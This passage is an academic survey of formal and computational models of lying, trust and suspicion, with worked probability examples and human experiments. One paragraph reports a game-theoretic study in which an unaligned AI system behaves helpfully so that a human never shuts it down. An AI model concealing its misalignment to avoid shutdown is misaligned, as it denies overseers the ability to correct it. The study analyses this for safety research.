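FIDE represents what Jones thinks at one moment. It does not include a procedure for getting from Pratt's remark to one of the boxes in the table. Isaac and Bridewell offer a rough recipe instead:

1. Set aside any categories that the context allows you to ignore.
2. Decide how much you need to know about the speaker's state of mind to choose your next action.
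3. Check whether a special rule applies, such as one that recognises the pattern of beliefs and goals in pandering.
4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.
5. Ask what the speaker believes about P.
6. If you still don't know enough to act, assume a motive or a belief, whichever is missing, and return to step 3.

The headache patient is a test case, with P as "he can take Tylenol", which the physician infers because he has taken Vicodin safely. She sets aside the possibility that he misspoke, since he went on to ask for a different drug. How much she needs to know depends on where she works. Isaac and Bridewell suggest that in an emergency room she only needs to know whether he is lying, so that she can treat him or turn him away. A general practitioner may also need to know why, because she should send away a patient who means to sell the drug but offer a treatment programme to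 one who is addicted.

At step 3, the physician finds no sign of pandering, because the patient has no reason to think she wants him to have an allergy. At step 4, the patient's preference for a narcotic suggests a motive, and a record of similar requests would strengthen the suspicion. At step 5, if he knows what Vicodin contains, he presumably believes P and is lying. If she is a general practitioner and still can't tell whether he is addicted or plans to resell the drug, she assumes one of these motives at step 6 and repeats the process.

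Steps 4 and 5 restate the original problem as instructions. The recipe does not specify what counts as evidence of a motive, how much evidence is enough, or when to abandon an assumption made at step 6. Isaac and Bridewell admit that the recipe is far from a well-defined computational procedure, and they leave the choice of inference rules to later work.

Isaac and Bridewell suggest a shortcut for step 1, ignoring misspeaking, ignorance and paltering in many contexts. Jones can then infer from Pratt's beliefs alone whether Pratt has an ulterior motive. Pratt has none if he believes what he said, and has one if he doesn't. If Jones already suspects a motive, he only has to decide between lying and bullshit. Isaac and Bridewell consider bullshit unlikely from a witness in court but perhaps as common as lying in water-cooler conversation. However, the shortcut would treat every speaker who misleads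 with true statements as having no ulterior motive, so it is a poor choice for a setting like a used-car lot.

In their later essay *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac describe the missing inference as abductive, meaning it goes from an observed effect to the cause that best explains it. In their example, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair says he is the best. Will then auditions for a television talent show, where the judges laugh until they cry. Either Alistair cannot tell good singing from bad, or he was being kind. If he otherwise has good taste in music, a polite lie is the more coherent explanation. Will reaches this explanation from evidence outside the conversation, and only after the lie has embarrassed him.

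### Does a liar have to intend to deceive the listener?

The traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive the person addressed. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A Logical Account of Lying*, formalised lying in a modal logic, and extended their analysis in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2014). The later paper has three operators: `B_a` for what agent *a* believes, `I_a` for what *a* intends, and `C_ab` for what *a* communicates to *b*. The basic definition of a lie about a sentence σ is

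`C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ`

Under one definition, a speaker lies if they communicate a statement, believe it is false, and intend the recipient to believe it. Isaac and Bridewell object to the last condition, which philosophers have long disputed. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and is made with an ulterior motive.

Sakama and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher James Mahon that the basic definition excludes. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, but the agent does not realise that the boss knows. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot expect the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant. He only wants the agent to think that the boss believes it. They cover this case by adding an alternative condition, `I_a B_b B_a σ`.

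They also define a "lie with objective", in which the speaker wants the recipient to reach a further conclusion. For example, a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes her, as long as he concludes that she can't talk. This definition no longer requires the speaker to intend the recipient to believe the statement itself, so it is close to an account based on motive.

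In all these versions, the speaker wants to influence what the person addressed believes. But Pratt might make his remark to Jones, who knows it is false, so that a colleague listening at the next desk will believe it. Isaac and Bridewell can count this as a lie because their account allows Pratt's goal to concern anyone's beliefs. They also point out that an intention to deceive usually serves some more important goal. Jones therefore has reason to look for that goal if he recognises the intention, and to suspect a lie if he already knows that Pratt wants to cause trouble in the office.

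Dropping the intention makes some jokes count as lies. Suppose Pratt is joking. He believes P, says not-P, and cares more about being funny than about literal truth. He meets both of Isaac and Bridewell's conditions for lying, but Sakama and colleagues exclude him because he does not intend Jones to believe him. Isaac and Bridewell also describe an ulterior motive informally, as a goal that outranks those implied by the conversation, and under that description a joke between friends might not be a lie. It is still a lie under their formal definition, in which any ordinary goal can defeat T. ViewGen's test for irony would be a useful addition.

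Whether a polite lie counts as deception depends on which norms the program's designer chose to include. In the later essay, Bridewell and Isaac treat politeness, brevity and relevance as norms alongside truthfulness, and reserve "deception proper" for cases where a goal outranks the standing norms. Alistair's compliment to Will then looks like one norm overriding another. In the 2014 version, where T is the only norm, his kindness would be an ulterior motive, and the compliment would be deceptive.

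Others define lying differently. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* defines a lie in its simplest form as saying something that one knows to be untrue, with no mention of intention or motive. This definition would count jokes that the speaker knows to be untrue as lies. It would also mean that Jones is not lying if he spitefully tries to send Pratt to the wrong room but happens to name the right one, because he cannot know that a true statement is untrue. Sakama's *Logical Definitions of Lying* (2011) formalises and compares twelve definitions from the philosophical literature.

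### What the logical definitions separate

Sakama and colleagues prove that any statement a speaker intends the recipient to believe must be sincere, a lie or bullshit, depending on whether the speaker believes it, disbelieves it or has no view. These are the three rows of Isaac and Bridewell's table, without the division by motive. Without that division, the logic classes a Pratt who is fishing for information as a bullshitter, because he asserts something he neither believes nor disbelieves. FIDE separates the two cases because the ignorant Pratt wants to know the answer and the bullshitter does not.

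The logic of Sakama and colleagues handles paltering better. It defines a half-truth with two propositions, the one the speaker states and the one he wants the recipient to infer. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her truthfully that he has a permanent job. He expects her to conclude that he has a stable income, but doesn't tell her that the company is almost bankrupt. He believes the statement and disbelieves the conclusion. By this definition, Pratt is telling a half-truth about Smith's flattery when he palters, as FIDE's table should have shown. He isn't telling one when he sincerely blames flattery for the promotion, because he then believes the conclusion too.

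Sakama and colleagues also rank the forms of dishonesty from mildest to worst: half-truths, withholding information, bullshit, and lies. They recommend that speakers use the mildest form that will achieve their aim. If John follows this recommendation, Mary can catch him in a half-truth and still trust him not to lie, but she needs evidence that he follows it. She cannot trust him this way under FIDE, because once John ranks marrying her above truthful speech, `defeat(X, T)` allows him to say anything that would help him marry her.

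Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an *incentive* to deceive in terms of the players' payoffs. They avoid beliefs and intentions because attributing these to artificial agents is contentious. In one of their games, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and a human must decide whether to shut it down without knowing which it is. The system gains or loses 1 point depending on whether its behaviour suits its type, and 10 points depending on whether it stays on. In the equilibrium they analyse, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. If she could see its type, she would shut it down whenever it was unaligned, so the system has an incentive to deceive her even though it has stated nothing. To apply this definition, a recipient would have to know what the other agent stands to gain,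 which is much the same information that Jones lacks about Pratt.

### What makes a recipient ask about motives

Like ViewGen's deception rule, every box in Isaac and Bridewell's table applies only when the recipient already believes P and hears not-P. Bridewell and Isaac discuss a used-car dealer who says that the wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, not know their condition, or be telling the truth to distract from a bad engine. In all three cases, a buyer with no opinion about the wheels has no contradiction to reason from.

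The buyer could start from the motive instead, since dealers plainly want to sell cars. Bridewell and Isaac hold that a statement is deceptive if an ulterior motive helped to generate it, even if it is true. Suppose a dealer cares more about selling than about honesty, and points out some rust because he thinks candour will win the buyer over. His statement is deceptive by this standard, though it is true and useful. The buyer may be right to be wary of such a dealer, but she can't tell from his motive which of his statements to doubt.

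Takahashi and Yokohama provide a procedure that starts from what the recipient thinks the speaker knows. In their example, Alice urges Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory because Charlie is generous. She knows that Charlie is also strict and that Bob dislikes strict professors. Bob keeps a predicted model of Alice's arguments and checks whether she would accept her own argument, given everything he thinks she knows. If he thinks she knows that Charlie is strict, he accuses her of hiding it, and she must immediately give an excuse. He adds the excuse to his model and checks again.

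The procedure can clear an honest speaker or expose a dishonest one. If Alice replies that Charlie is strict but has connections that would help Bob's career, Bob has no further grounds for suspicion. If she instead denies that Charlie is strict, citing the excellent grade he gave her for a mediocre report, Bob can object that many students failed. If she has no answer, the procedure classifies her as dishonest, even if she was honest.

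But Alice can also escape suspicion with another dishonest excuse. She says that the failures are only a rumour, and that she saw on the noticeboard that everyone passed. She knows of an argument against this, but it isn't in Bob's model of her, so he stops suspecting her and accepts her earlier excuse as well.

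## How far to believe a speaker who may be deceptive

Bob ends his exchange with Alice by either accusing her or believing her. Many recipients instead have some doubt about a speaker whose information they still need. In *Deception and Suspicion in Medical Interactions*, Castelfranchi, de Rosis and Grasso came to this problem through XANTHIPPE, their program for simulating medical dialogues in which the two sides disagree. XANTHIPPE behaved believably in most of the simpler situations but could not handle evasion, reticence, omission or stronger forms of deception.

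A suspicious recipient has to ascribe beliefs to the speaker and decide how much weight to give her statement. Carofiglio, de Rosis and Castelfranchi (2001) addressed both tasks in a three-page conference paper, *Ascribing and Weighting Beliefs in Deceptive Information Exchanges*. All three also worked on Mouth of Truth, a program that uses a belief network. A similar network can calculate how much weight the statement deserves.

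### Competence, honesty and interest

A speaker may say something false because she is mistaken or because she is lying. She will usually lie only if she gains from being believed, so the recipient has to judge her competence, her honesty and her interest in the matter. Sperber et al. (2010) argue that incompetence is a smaller problem than deception. Other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly, and in many situations misleading us serves them best.

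*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes every source as a person with a "hidden agenda" of beliefs, desires and biases. Its epigraph is Mandy Rice-Davies's reply to a man's denial in 1963: "Well, he would, wouldn't he?" His denial was no evidence either way if he would have made it whether or not the story was true, so she did not need to show that he was lying.

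A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a man would deny a true story as readily as a false one, his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. If he would always deny a false story but would admit to a true one half the time, his denial is twice as probable when the story is false, so it is some evidence against the story.

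### Working out the discount

In the earlier rain example, whose numbers are invented, Pratt gives rain a probability of 0.6 and a dry terrace floor 0.42 before Jones speaks. He now also gives a probability of 0.2 to her being a deceiver who says "the floor is dry" whatever its state. If she is honest, she has looked at the floor and reports it correctly. He assumes that her honesty is independent of the weather.

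| Jones | Floor | Probability | Does she say "dry"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Dry | 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336 | Yes |
| Honest | Wet | 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464 | No |
| Deceiver | Dry | 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084 | Yes |
| Deceiver | Wet | 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.116 | Yes |

When she says "dry", Pratt can rule out the second row. The other three add up to 0.536, and he divides by that total:

1. The floor is dry in two of the remaining rows, so its probability is (0.336 + 0.084) / 0.536 = 0.784.
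2. Jones is a deceiver in two of them, so the probability of that is (0.084 + 0.116) / 0.536 = 0.373.
3. The probability of rain is 0.143 if the floor is dry and 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.931 if it is wet. Weighting these by how likely each state of the floor now is gives 0.784 × 0.143 + 0.216 × 0.931 = 0.313.

If he had trusted Jones fully, her statement would have lowered his belief in rain from 0.6 to 0.143. Instead, his belief falls to 0.313, which is 63 per cent of that distance. This is also the probability, after the statement, that Jones is honest. If she is honest, his belief should fall to 0.143. If she is a deceiver, he learns nothing from her statement and his belief should stay at 0.6. The average of these two values, weighted 0.627 to 0.373, is 0.313.

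A suspicion of 20 per cent thus reduces the effect of Jones's statement by 37 per cent, because the statement itself makes her seem more likely to be deceiving. A deceiver is certain to say "dry", while an honest speaker had only a 0.42 chance of being able to, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4, in favour of her being a deceiver. The reduction would be smaller if the floor had been likely to be dry anyway. With a prior probability of rain of only 0.1, the floor has a 0.82 probability of being dry, and the same statement raises the listener's suspicion from 0.2 to just 0.234.

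Ivan, the sceptical car buyer in Sarkadi and colleagues' model, believes the opposite of whatever a distrusted dealer says. Pratt has no reason to go that far. Even if he were certain that Jones was a deceiver of this kind, his probability would only return to 0.6, where it was before she spoke. To conclude that the floor was wet, he would have to think she was more likely to say "dry" when it was wet than when it was dry.

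### How much rests on the 0.2

The starting suspicion is the least certain number in the calculation, and the results move a good deal with it:

| Suspicion before she speaks | Dry floor | Rain | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.935 | 0.194 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.879 | 0.238 | 0.209 |
| 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.465 | 0.704 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 1 |

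Suppose, as before, that Pratt goes out to look if his probability for rain is 0.3 or more. He then stays at his desk if his initial suspicion is below 0.18, and catches Jones if it is above. Nobody can estimate a colleague's dishonesty precisely enough to separate 0.15 from 0.2, so in this case the calculation does not settle what he should do. If he instead goes out only when his probability for rain is at least 0.5, he stays in unless his suspicion reaches 0.6, and a rough estimate is enough.

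Splitting the 0.2 into interest and honesty helps him see what would change it. He might put the probability that Jones has some reason to keep him indoors at 0.4, and the probability that she would lie for such a reason at 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. If he learns that she has no reason, his belief in rain falls to 0.143. If he learns that she has one, his suspicion starts at 0.5 and his belief in rain ends at 0.465. A recipient who stores only an overall level of trust would have to invent a new number to make either adjustment.

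Pratt must account for Jones's competence separately from her honesty. Suppose again that an honest Jones has only an even chance of having seen the floor, and that she otherwise guesses "dry" with the probability Pratt gave to a dry floor before she spoke. The probability of a dry floor falls from 0.784 to 0.602, and that of rain rises to 0.457. The probability that she is a deceiver is still 0.373, because an honest speaker who sometimes guesses at that rate says "dry" just as often overall as one who always looks.

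The assumption that Jones's honesty is unrelated to the weather is harder to defend. She is lying because it rained and she forgot the cushions, and she would have had nothing to hide if it had stayed dry. If Pratt thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she is a deceiver when it has rained and no chance when it has not, his overall suspicion is still 0.2, but her statement leaves his belief in rain at 0.4 instead of 0.313. The rain she denies is part of the evidence that she has a motive to lie, so a recipient who treats her honesty and the weather as independent will believe her too readily.

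Pratt's conclusions also depend on the kind of deceiver he suspects. If the deceiver always states the opposite of the truth, regardless of the weather, and Pratt's initial suspicion is again 0.2, hearing "the floor is dry" would leave him with probabilities of 0.743 for a dry floor, 0.345 for rain and 0.257 for a deceiver. His suspicion rises less than it does with a speaker who has a fixed story, because that speaker would always say "dry", while this one would say it only if the floor were wet.

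Pratt can also ask Carter, who is honest and whom he considers 90 per cent reliable about the floor. In the original model, if Carter says "dry", the probability that Jones is a deceiver falls from 0.373 to 0.224. If Carter says "wet", it rises to 0.77. The more likely it is that the floor was dry, the less Pratt needs deception to account for what Jones said, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Even if Pratt goes outside and finds the floor dry, his suspicion only falls back to 0.2, because a deceiver would have said the same thing, which happened to be true this time.

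If he discovers instead that she is a deceiver, he should go back to 0.6 for rain and 0.42 for a dry floor. A program can do this easily if it has kept its original figures. *Suspicion and discounting*, a psychology chapter, treats ignoring a falsehood after discovering it as a separate task from preparing for falsehoods while still receiving information, and discusses how people do both.

### Trust built from beliefs about the speaker's goals

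A recipient may know too little about a speaker to put a probability on her dishonesty, but may still know what she wants. *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, 2016) models a recipient that accepts a statement to a degree that depends on its own goals, its beliefs about the speaker's goals, the statement's credibility and the context. The model builds on work by Castelfranchi and Falcone, who held that only an agent with goals and beliefs of its own can trust another. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Pezzulo had developed a fuzzy model in which trust in a source is also a matter of degree.

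Da Costa Pereira and colleagues use possibility theory, which is related to fuzzy logic. They chose it for cases with too little data to compute probabilities. The theory gives each state of the world a possibility from 0 to 1, based on how compatible the state is with the evidence, and at least one state must get 1. The degree of belief in a claim is 1 minus the highest possibility of any state in which the claim is false. If the highest possibility of any state in which Jones is untrustworthy is 0.3, Pratt believes that she is trustworthy to degree 0.7, which is his trust in her. His distrust is the degree to which he believes that she is untrustworthy.

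If Pratt knows nothing about Jones, it is fully possible that she is a deceiver and fully possible that she is not, and his trust and distrust are both 0. A probability cannot represent this, because a 0.5 probability that she is a deceiver could mean that he knows nothing about her or that he has studied her for years and found her dishonest half the time.

The same rules make it hard to express trust mixed with suspicion. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues describe trust and distrust as linked dimensions that can coexist, but their equations set one to 0 whenever the other is above 0. In the rain example, Pratt thinks Jones is probably honest but has some reason to lie. The equations allow him to trust her a little or distrust her a little, but not both at once.

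To arrive at these degrees, the recipient first classifies the speaker by what it calls her nature, an idea that the model takes from the economist Carlo Cipolla's theory of human stupidity. The classification asks whether her actions usually benefit her, whether they usually harm others, and whether their effect on others is smaller than their effect on her. The answers give eight kinds of speaker. The recipient then compares her goals with its own. If Pratt wants to attend the afternoon meeting, the possible relations are these:

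| Relation between the goals | What Jones might want |
|---|---|
| If she succeeds, so does he | Both of them at the meeting |
| Either can succeed without the other | To finish a report |
| If he succeeds, so does she, but not the reverse | Someone from their office there, and Carter would do |
| They cannot both succeed | Pratt to miss the meeting |

A look-up table for each relation between goals assigns degrees of trust and distrust to all eight kinds of speaker. When the goals conflict, trust never exceeds 0.5 and distrust is complete for five of the eight kinds, compared with only two when her success guarantees his. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues offer these tables as a minimal mechanism and stipulate the values, much as Pratt stipulated 0.2.

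The model represents a speaker's competence separately, through the recipient's beliefs about which subjects the speaker is competent in. A fuzzy measure gives the degree to which a statement belongs to each subject. The recipient may also know enough to judge the statement without considering who made it.

Conflicting goals are only a rough guide to whether a speaker has reason to mislead with a particular statement. Jones and Pratt may be competing for the last long block and still have no reason to mislead each other about the weather, while a friend who shares all of Pratt's larger goals may lie about a surprise party. The belief network handles this more directly because its entry for a deceiver is the probability that she would make this statement if it were false, but someone has to supply that probability for each statement.

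The recipient might also want to reason about why it trusts someone. Amgoud and Demolombe, in *Arguing about Trust in Information Sources*, distinguish six basic forms of trust. Their system treats "I trust Jones" as a belief open to argument, like the belief that the window is closed.

### Inspectors who may be working for the mob

Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, tested whether people weigh possibly deceptive reports as a belief network would. They asked 180 people, recruited online in the UK, to investigate whether a suspect was a mob's hitman, starting from a 10 per cent probability that he was. Two inspectors would report on him, each correct 95 per cent of the time if honest. There was a 10 per cent chance that both were secretly working with the mob, in which case they knew the truth and would always lie about it.

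With these numbers, the inspectors' reports should have very different effects on suspicion:

- **Both say that he is not the hitman.** Honest inspectors would agree on this with a probability of 0.81, but liars would say it only if he were the hitman, which has a probability of 0.1. The chance that they are corrupt should drop from 10 per cent to about 1.
- **Both say that he is.** Honest inspectors would agree on this with a probability of only 0.09, and liars with a probability of 0.9. The chance that they are corrupt should rise to 52 per cent. The chance that he is the hitman should be only 47 per cent, although two reports from inspectors known to be honest would have made it 98.
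- **They contradict each other.** Corrupt inspectors would both have lied and so agreed. The chance that they are corrupt should be 0.

Each participant heard one of these combinations and then, in separate stages, a forensic expert and an eyewitness who agreed with each other. After each stage, participants estimated both probabilities on a slider and said whether each had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Pilditch and colleagues fitted a separate network to each participant, using the starting probabilities that person had repeated back.

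When both inspectors cleared the suspect, participants became more suspicious of the inspectors, although they should have become much less suspicious. Only 10 per cent correctly said that the probability of corruption had gone down, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When both inspectors accused the suspect, 28 per cent correctly said that the probability had gone up, and the estimates did not rise far enough. When the inspectors contradicted each other, participants put the chance of corruption at 25 per cent on average, but it should have been 0.

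Pilditch and colleagues attribute the first two errors to base-rate neglect, ignoring how probable something was before the evidence arrived. The man was probably innocent to begin with, so hearing that he was innocent was unsurprising, and participants did not allow for this.

The participants' answers would also make sense if they had assumed that anyone working for the mob would protect its hitman, and so would clear the suspect whatever the truth. A corrupt inspector would then resemble the Jones who always says "dry". Two reports clearing the suspect should then raise the chance of corruption slightly, from 10 to 12 per cent, and "increased" would be the right answer. The instructions ruled this out by stating that corrupt inspectors would also frame an innocent man, but the experiment cannot show whether participants ignored that instruction or the base rate.

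Participants did better when the other two witnesses reported. The table gives the share who correctly judged which way the probability of corruption had moved, in groups of about 30:

| Inspectors said | Other witnesses said | After the inspectors | After the forensic expert | After the eyewitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitman | Hitman | 30% | 60% | 57% |
| Not hitman | Not hitman | 3% | 56% | 59% |
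| Hitman | Not hitman | 26% | 77% | 68% |
| Not hitman | Hitman | 18% | 71% | 61% |

Most people therefore grasp the direction of explaining away, trusting the inspectors more when an independent witness agrees with them and less when one does not. They are worse at judging how much to adjust that trust. The gap between participants' estimates of corruption and the network's narrowed in only one of the four groups, the one where everybody accused the suspect. Participants who had overestimated corruption after the inspectors cleared him still overestimated it by about as much. The extra witnesses made the question easier but did not correct the mistake about the base rate.

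In a belief network, a speaker's motive matters only because it affects how accurate her statement is likely to be. If Pratt can see the floor for himself, her motive should not affect whether he calls her statement true. But Boston College's *Putting truth to the test* summarises experiments in which Americans knew exactly how accurate a claim was, and whether they called it true still depended partly on whether they thought its source meant to inform or to deceive.

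### A speaker with an open reason to lie

In the mob experiment, participants were told how a corrupt inspector would behave. Usually a recipient has to infer how a speaker will behave from what the speaker wants and expects. *Attempting to detect a lie* (Grabova, Nielsen and Weizsäcker, 2023) measured these nested beliefs in a game where the speaker's incentive was clear to both players.

The 251 participants played in pairs. A computer chose Table A or Table B with equal probability and showed the choice only to the speaker. The speaker then told the recipient that it was A or B, truthfully or not, and the recipient guessed which it was. A correct guess earned the recipient 12 euros and the speaker 4, and a wrong guess reversed the payments. Each participant played once in each role, without learning the result of the first game before playing the second. The main analysis used only the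 first game.

Participants also stated their beliefs and were paid for accuracy. Recipients estimated how likely the message was to be true and what probability the speaker had given to their following it. The higher the second estimate, the lower the first should be. Recipients should expect a lie if they think the speaker expects to be believed, because lying would then earn the speaker more, and the truth if they think the speaker expects disbelief.

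Recipients did the reverse. The more they thought the speaker expected them to follow the message, the more likely they were to believe it (a rank correlation of 0.21) and to follow it (0.20). Among those who thought the speaker expected them to follow the message, 72 per cent did so, compared with 60 per cent of those who thought the opposite. Both correlations are weak but statistically significant.

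The speakers did reason as the theory predicts. Those who expected the recipient to follow the message lied 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who expected the opposite. Grabova and colleagues conclude that speakers exploit credulity but recipients fail to see this.

Despite the mistake, recipients would have done best to follow every message, because two thirds of the speakers told the truth even though they would have earned three times as much by deceiving the recipient. Even among speakers who expected to be believed, most told the truth. A model that discounted messages just because the two players' interests were opposed would have done worse than one that believed them all. Some of the true messages may still have been meant to deceive, like Sergei's remark to Natasha.

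Pratt's figure of 0.2 reflects how likely Jones is to be a deceiver, but not how her readiness to lie depends on whether she expects to get away with it. If Pratt has believed everything Jones has told him this week, and she has noticed, he should start from a figure above 0.2.

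## Whether tests of coherence and plausibility catch a consistent deceiver

Pratt's figure of 0.2 is a guess about Jones's character and motives, but he could also test what she says. ViewGen and Bridewell and Isaac's physician both test a speaker's statements only after they find a contradiction. A consistent deceiver's statements contradict neither one another nor anything the recipient can check, so neither model would ever test them.

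Suppose Jones tells Pratt that the terrace floor is dry. He can compare her statement with three things:

| Pratt compares her statement with | Example of a failure | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Her other statements | She later mentions stepping in a puddle out there | A record of what she has said |
| His own beliefs | He heard rain on the skylight | Relevant beliefs that are true |
| Other sources | Carter says he got his shoes wet on the terrace | A source that did not rely on Jones |

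Agreement among Jones's own statements is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because a made-up story can also be consistent. Comparing her statements with Pratt's beliefs adds some outside information, but it counts against honest speakers who report something new. If Jones truthfully says that the organiser has cancelled the meeting, her statement fits Pratt's beliefs badly because he did not know about the cancellation, which is also why he needs to hear it. A coherence check combines these two comparisons. Other sources can add more evidence if they are independent of Jones.

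### Comparing an honest explanation with a deceptive one

Even before a contradiction appears, a recipient can ask whether honesty or deceit better explains everything he has observed. Thagard (1992), in *Adversarial Problem Solving*, applies a theory of explanatory coherence to opponents in war, business and games. To anticipate an opponent, an agent must model the opponent, including the opponent's model of the agent. Thagard holds that explanatory coherence captures part of this reasoning, particularly where deception is involved. The rest includes deduction, analogy and generalising from examples.

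ECHO, a computer implementation of the theory, represents each proposition as a unit in a network. Positive links join propositions that cohere, such as a hypothesis and a fact it explains, while negative links join propositions that contradict each other or compete to explain the same fact. ECHO gives observed facts some support of their own, then repeatedly adjusts each unit's value according to the values of the units linked to it. When the values settle, it accepts the propositions with high values and rejects those with low ones. Hypotheses get higher values if they explain more facts and need fewer accompanying assumptions.

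Here is how Pratt might apply this to Jones's remark, in an example that is not Thagard's:

1. The facts are that Jones said the floor was dry and that the sky is clear.
2. On the honest explanation, it did not rain, the floor is dry, and Jones saw it.
3. On the deceptive explanation, it rained, Jones has a reason to hide this, and she thinks he will believe her.
4. The two explanations compete, so support for one counts against the other.

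With only these facts, the honest explanation is more plausible. It accounts for the remark without a hidden motive and fits the clear sky better. If Pratt then notices that Jones's coat is wet and that she is standing in front of the blind, the deceptive explanation accounts for two more facts and may become the more plausible one. A search for contradictions would have missed both facts, because neither contradicts anything she said.

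The comparison catches only careless liars. Suspicion always requires an extra assumption about motive, which is justified only if it explains something that honesty does not. Jones can avoid leaving anything unexplained by hanging up her coat, or by mentioning that she has been watering the plants. As long as honesty explains everything Pratt can observe, the preference for simpler explanations favours Jones.

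### Reasoning from a supposed falsehood

Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, look for signs of deception in how speakers arrive at their claims, because liars can choose their words carefully. They propose that liars start from the conclusion they want to reach, suppose it is true, and work out the rest of the story from there. For example, someone who has to fake opposition to abortion will offer arguments because they support that position, whether or not he believes them.

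Li and Santos, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, point out that reasoning from a supposition can follow exactly the same course as reasoning from a true belief. If Jones supposes that the floor is dry and works out what follows, she concludes, as an honest person who saw a dry floor would, that the deckchairs can go out, nobody needs a mop, and the cushions are fine. Each step is valid, so a recipient who looks for faulty reasoning will find none.

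But Li and Santos don't conclude that such lies are undetectable. The liar still has her real beliefs, which influence the parts of the story that she does not deliberately change. They therefore measure two kinds of discrepancy. Inconsistency is how far a claim departs from what this speaker would normally believe. Untruthfulness is how far it departs from what honest people who reach the same conclusion believe. Someone who has changed her mind shows only inconsistency, and someone with an original idea shows only untruthfulness. Random errors can produce both, so Li and Santos suggest three further signs of a deliberate lie:

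- The changes spread from the main false claim to closely connected claims and fade with distance.
- The claims that the liar changed most look convincing, while details that she neglected do not.
- The changed claims help to support the conclusion.

Li and Santos tested these ideas on one simulated liar, taken from a court case in a Hong Kong television drama. A celebrity falsely accuses a fan of rape and claims that he came to her party uninvited and drugged her. She had actually invited him and taken the drugs herself. Li and Santos gave the accuser a belief network of 16 propositions and built a second network for a woman whose accusation is true. The two networks have identical links and differ only in two starting probabilities, so the liar has the same common sense as an honest accuser.

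To generate the lie, the program adds the false accusation to the accuser's network as if it were evidence. It then finds the most probable complete state of affairs and recalculates the probability of each proposition with the others held fixed. This keeps the story consistent. If a program chose the likeliest value for each proposition separately, it could produce an impossible story. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, for example, it would have every ticket lose, because each one probably will. Finally, the program turns each probability into "true", "false" or "unknown". Thirteen of the 16 results match what the character claims in the drama.

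Li and Santos also created 29 truthful agents by slightly altering the two networks, and ran every agent 100 times to establish how it behaved when honest. They predicted what the accuser would normally believe from the agents whose beliefs tend to vary with hers, and measured how far the story differed from this prediction. For comparison, they made misinformed stories by adding random errors.

| Measure | Deceptive story | Misinformed stories |
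|---|---|---|
| Changed claims flagged as unlike the speaker | 8 of 9 | Not given |
| Correlation between inconsistency and untruthfulness | −0.52 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Inconsistent claims that fit the conclusion and evidence | 6 of 7 | About 0 of 3 |

The accuser's lies can be detected because the program compares her claims with her own honest record. Li and Santos flag a claim if it lies more than three standard deviations from the prediction. The nine claims she changed are between 2.9 and 4.6 standard deviations away, and the ones she left alone are all within 0.5. But compared with honest people who make the same accusation, none of her claims is off by more than 1.6, so a recipient who had never met her and used the same threshold would find nothing wrong. The method also relies on the record containing no lies. If she had told the same lies from the beginning, the program's predictions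 would have reflected them.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on 12 claims, and two of them produce it. These are whether the fan was new to the club and whether he had refused to pay, both of which the liar neglected. Without these two claims, the published figures give a correlation of about +0.35, which is within the range for misinformed stories. A liar who had also thought about them would not have produced the negative correlation.

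The last measure in the table separates a purposeful story from a random one, but not a lie from the truth, because a genuine victim's claims would also fit her conclusion and the evidence. The simulated liar reasons exactly as Li and Santos suppose liars do, so the experiment cannot show that real liars reason this way. Li and Santos used a fictional case because real cases seldom come with both a known truth and enough information about the speaker's reasoning. They planned to apply the model to survey data later.

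### Why a consistent deceiver passes

The accuser's story already looked much like an honest one, although she was not trying to pass Li and Santos's test. A speaker who knows that the recipient will check her story can do better. The argument that she will pass has four premises:

1. The test scores only how well her statements fit one another and what the recipient believes or can check.
2. She can predict that score.
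3. Some false story that serves her aim fits as well as the truth.
4. She can find that story and keep to it.

If all four hold, she passes as often as an honest speaker, and a pass says little about her honesty.

Jones could tell such a story about the terrace. Suppose Pratt raises the blind and sees a clear sky and a wet floor. On the probabilities used earlier, his belief in rain rises to 0.84. Jones then says that she hosed the terrace an hour ago. If he accepts this, he would expect a wet floor whether or not it had rained, so the floor is no longer evidence of rain. His belief falls to 0.36, the same as if he had seen only the sky. Her lie contradicts nothing he has seen, and it explains the wet floor.

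How strongly a pass suggests honesty depends on how often liars pass compared with honest speakers. In this illustration, Pratt starts with a 0.2 probability that the speaker is deceiving him, and honest speakers pass 95 per cent of the time.

| How often liars pass | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

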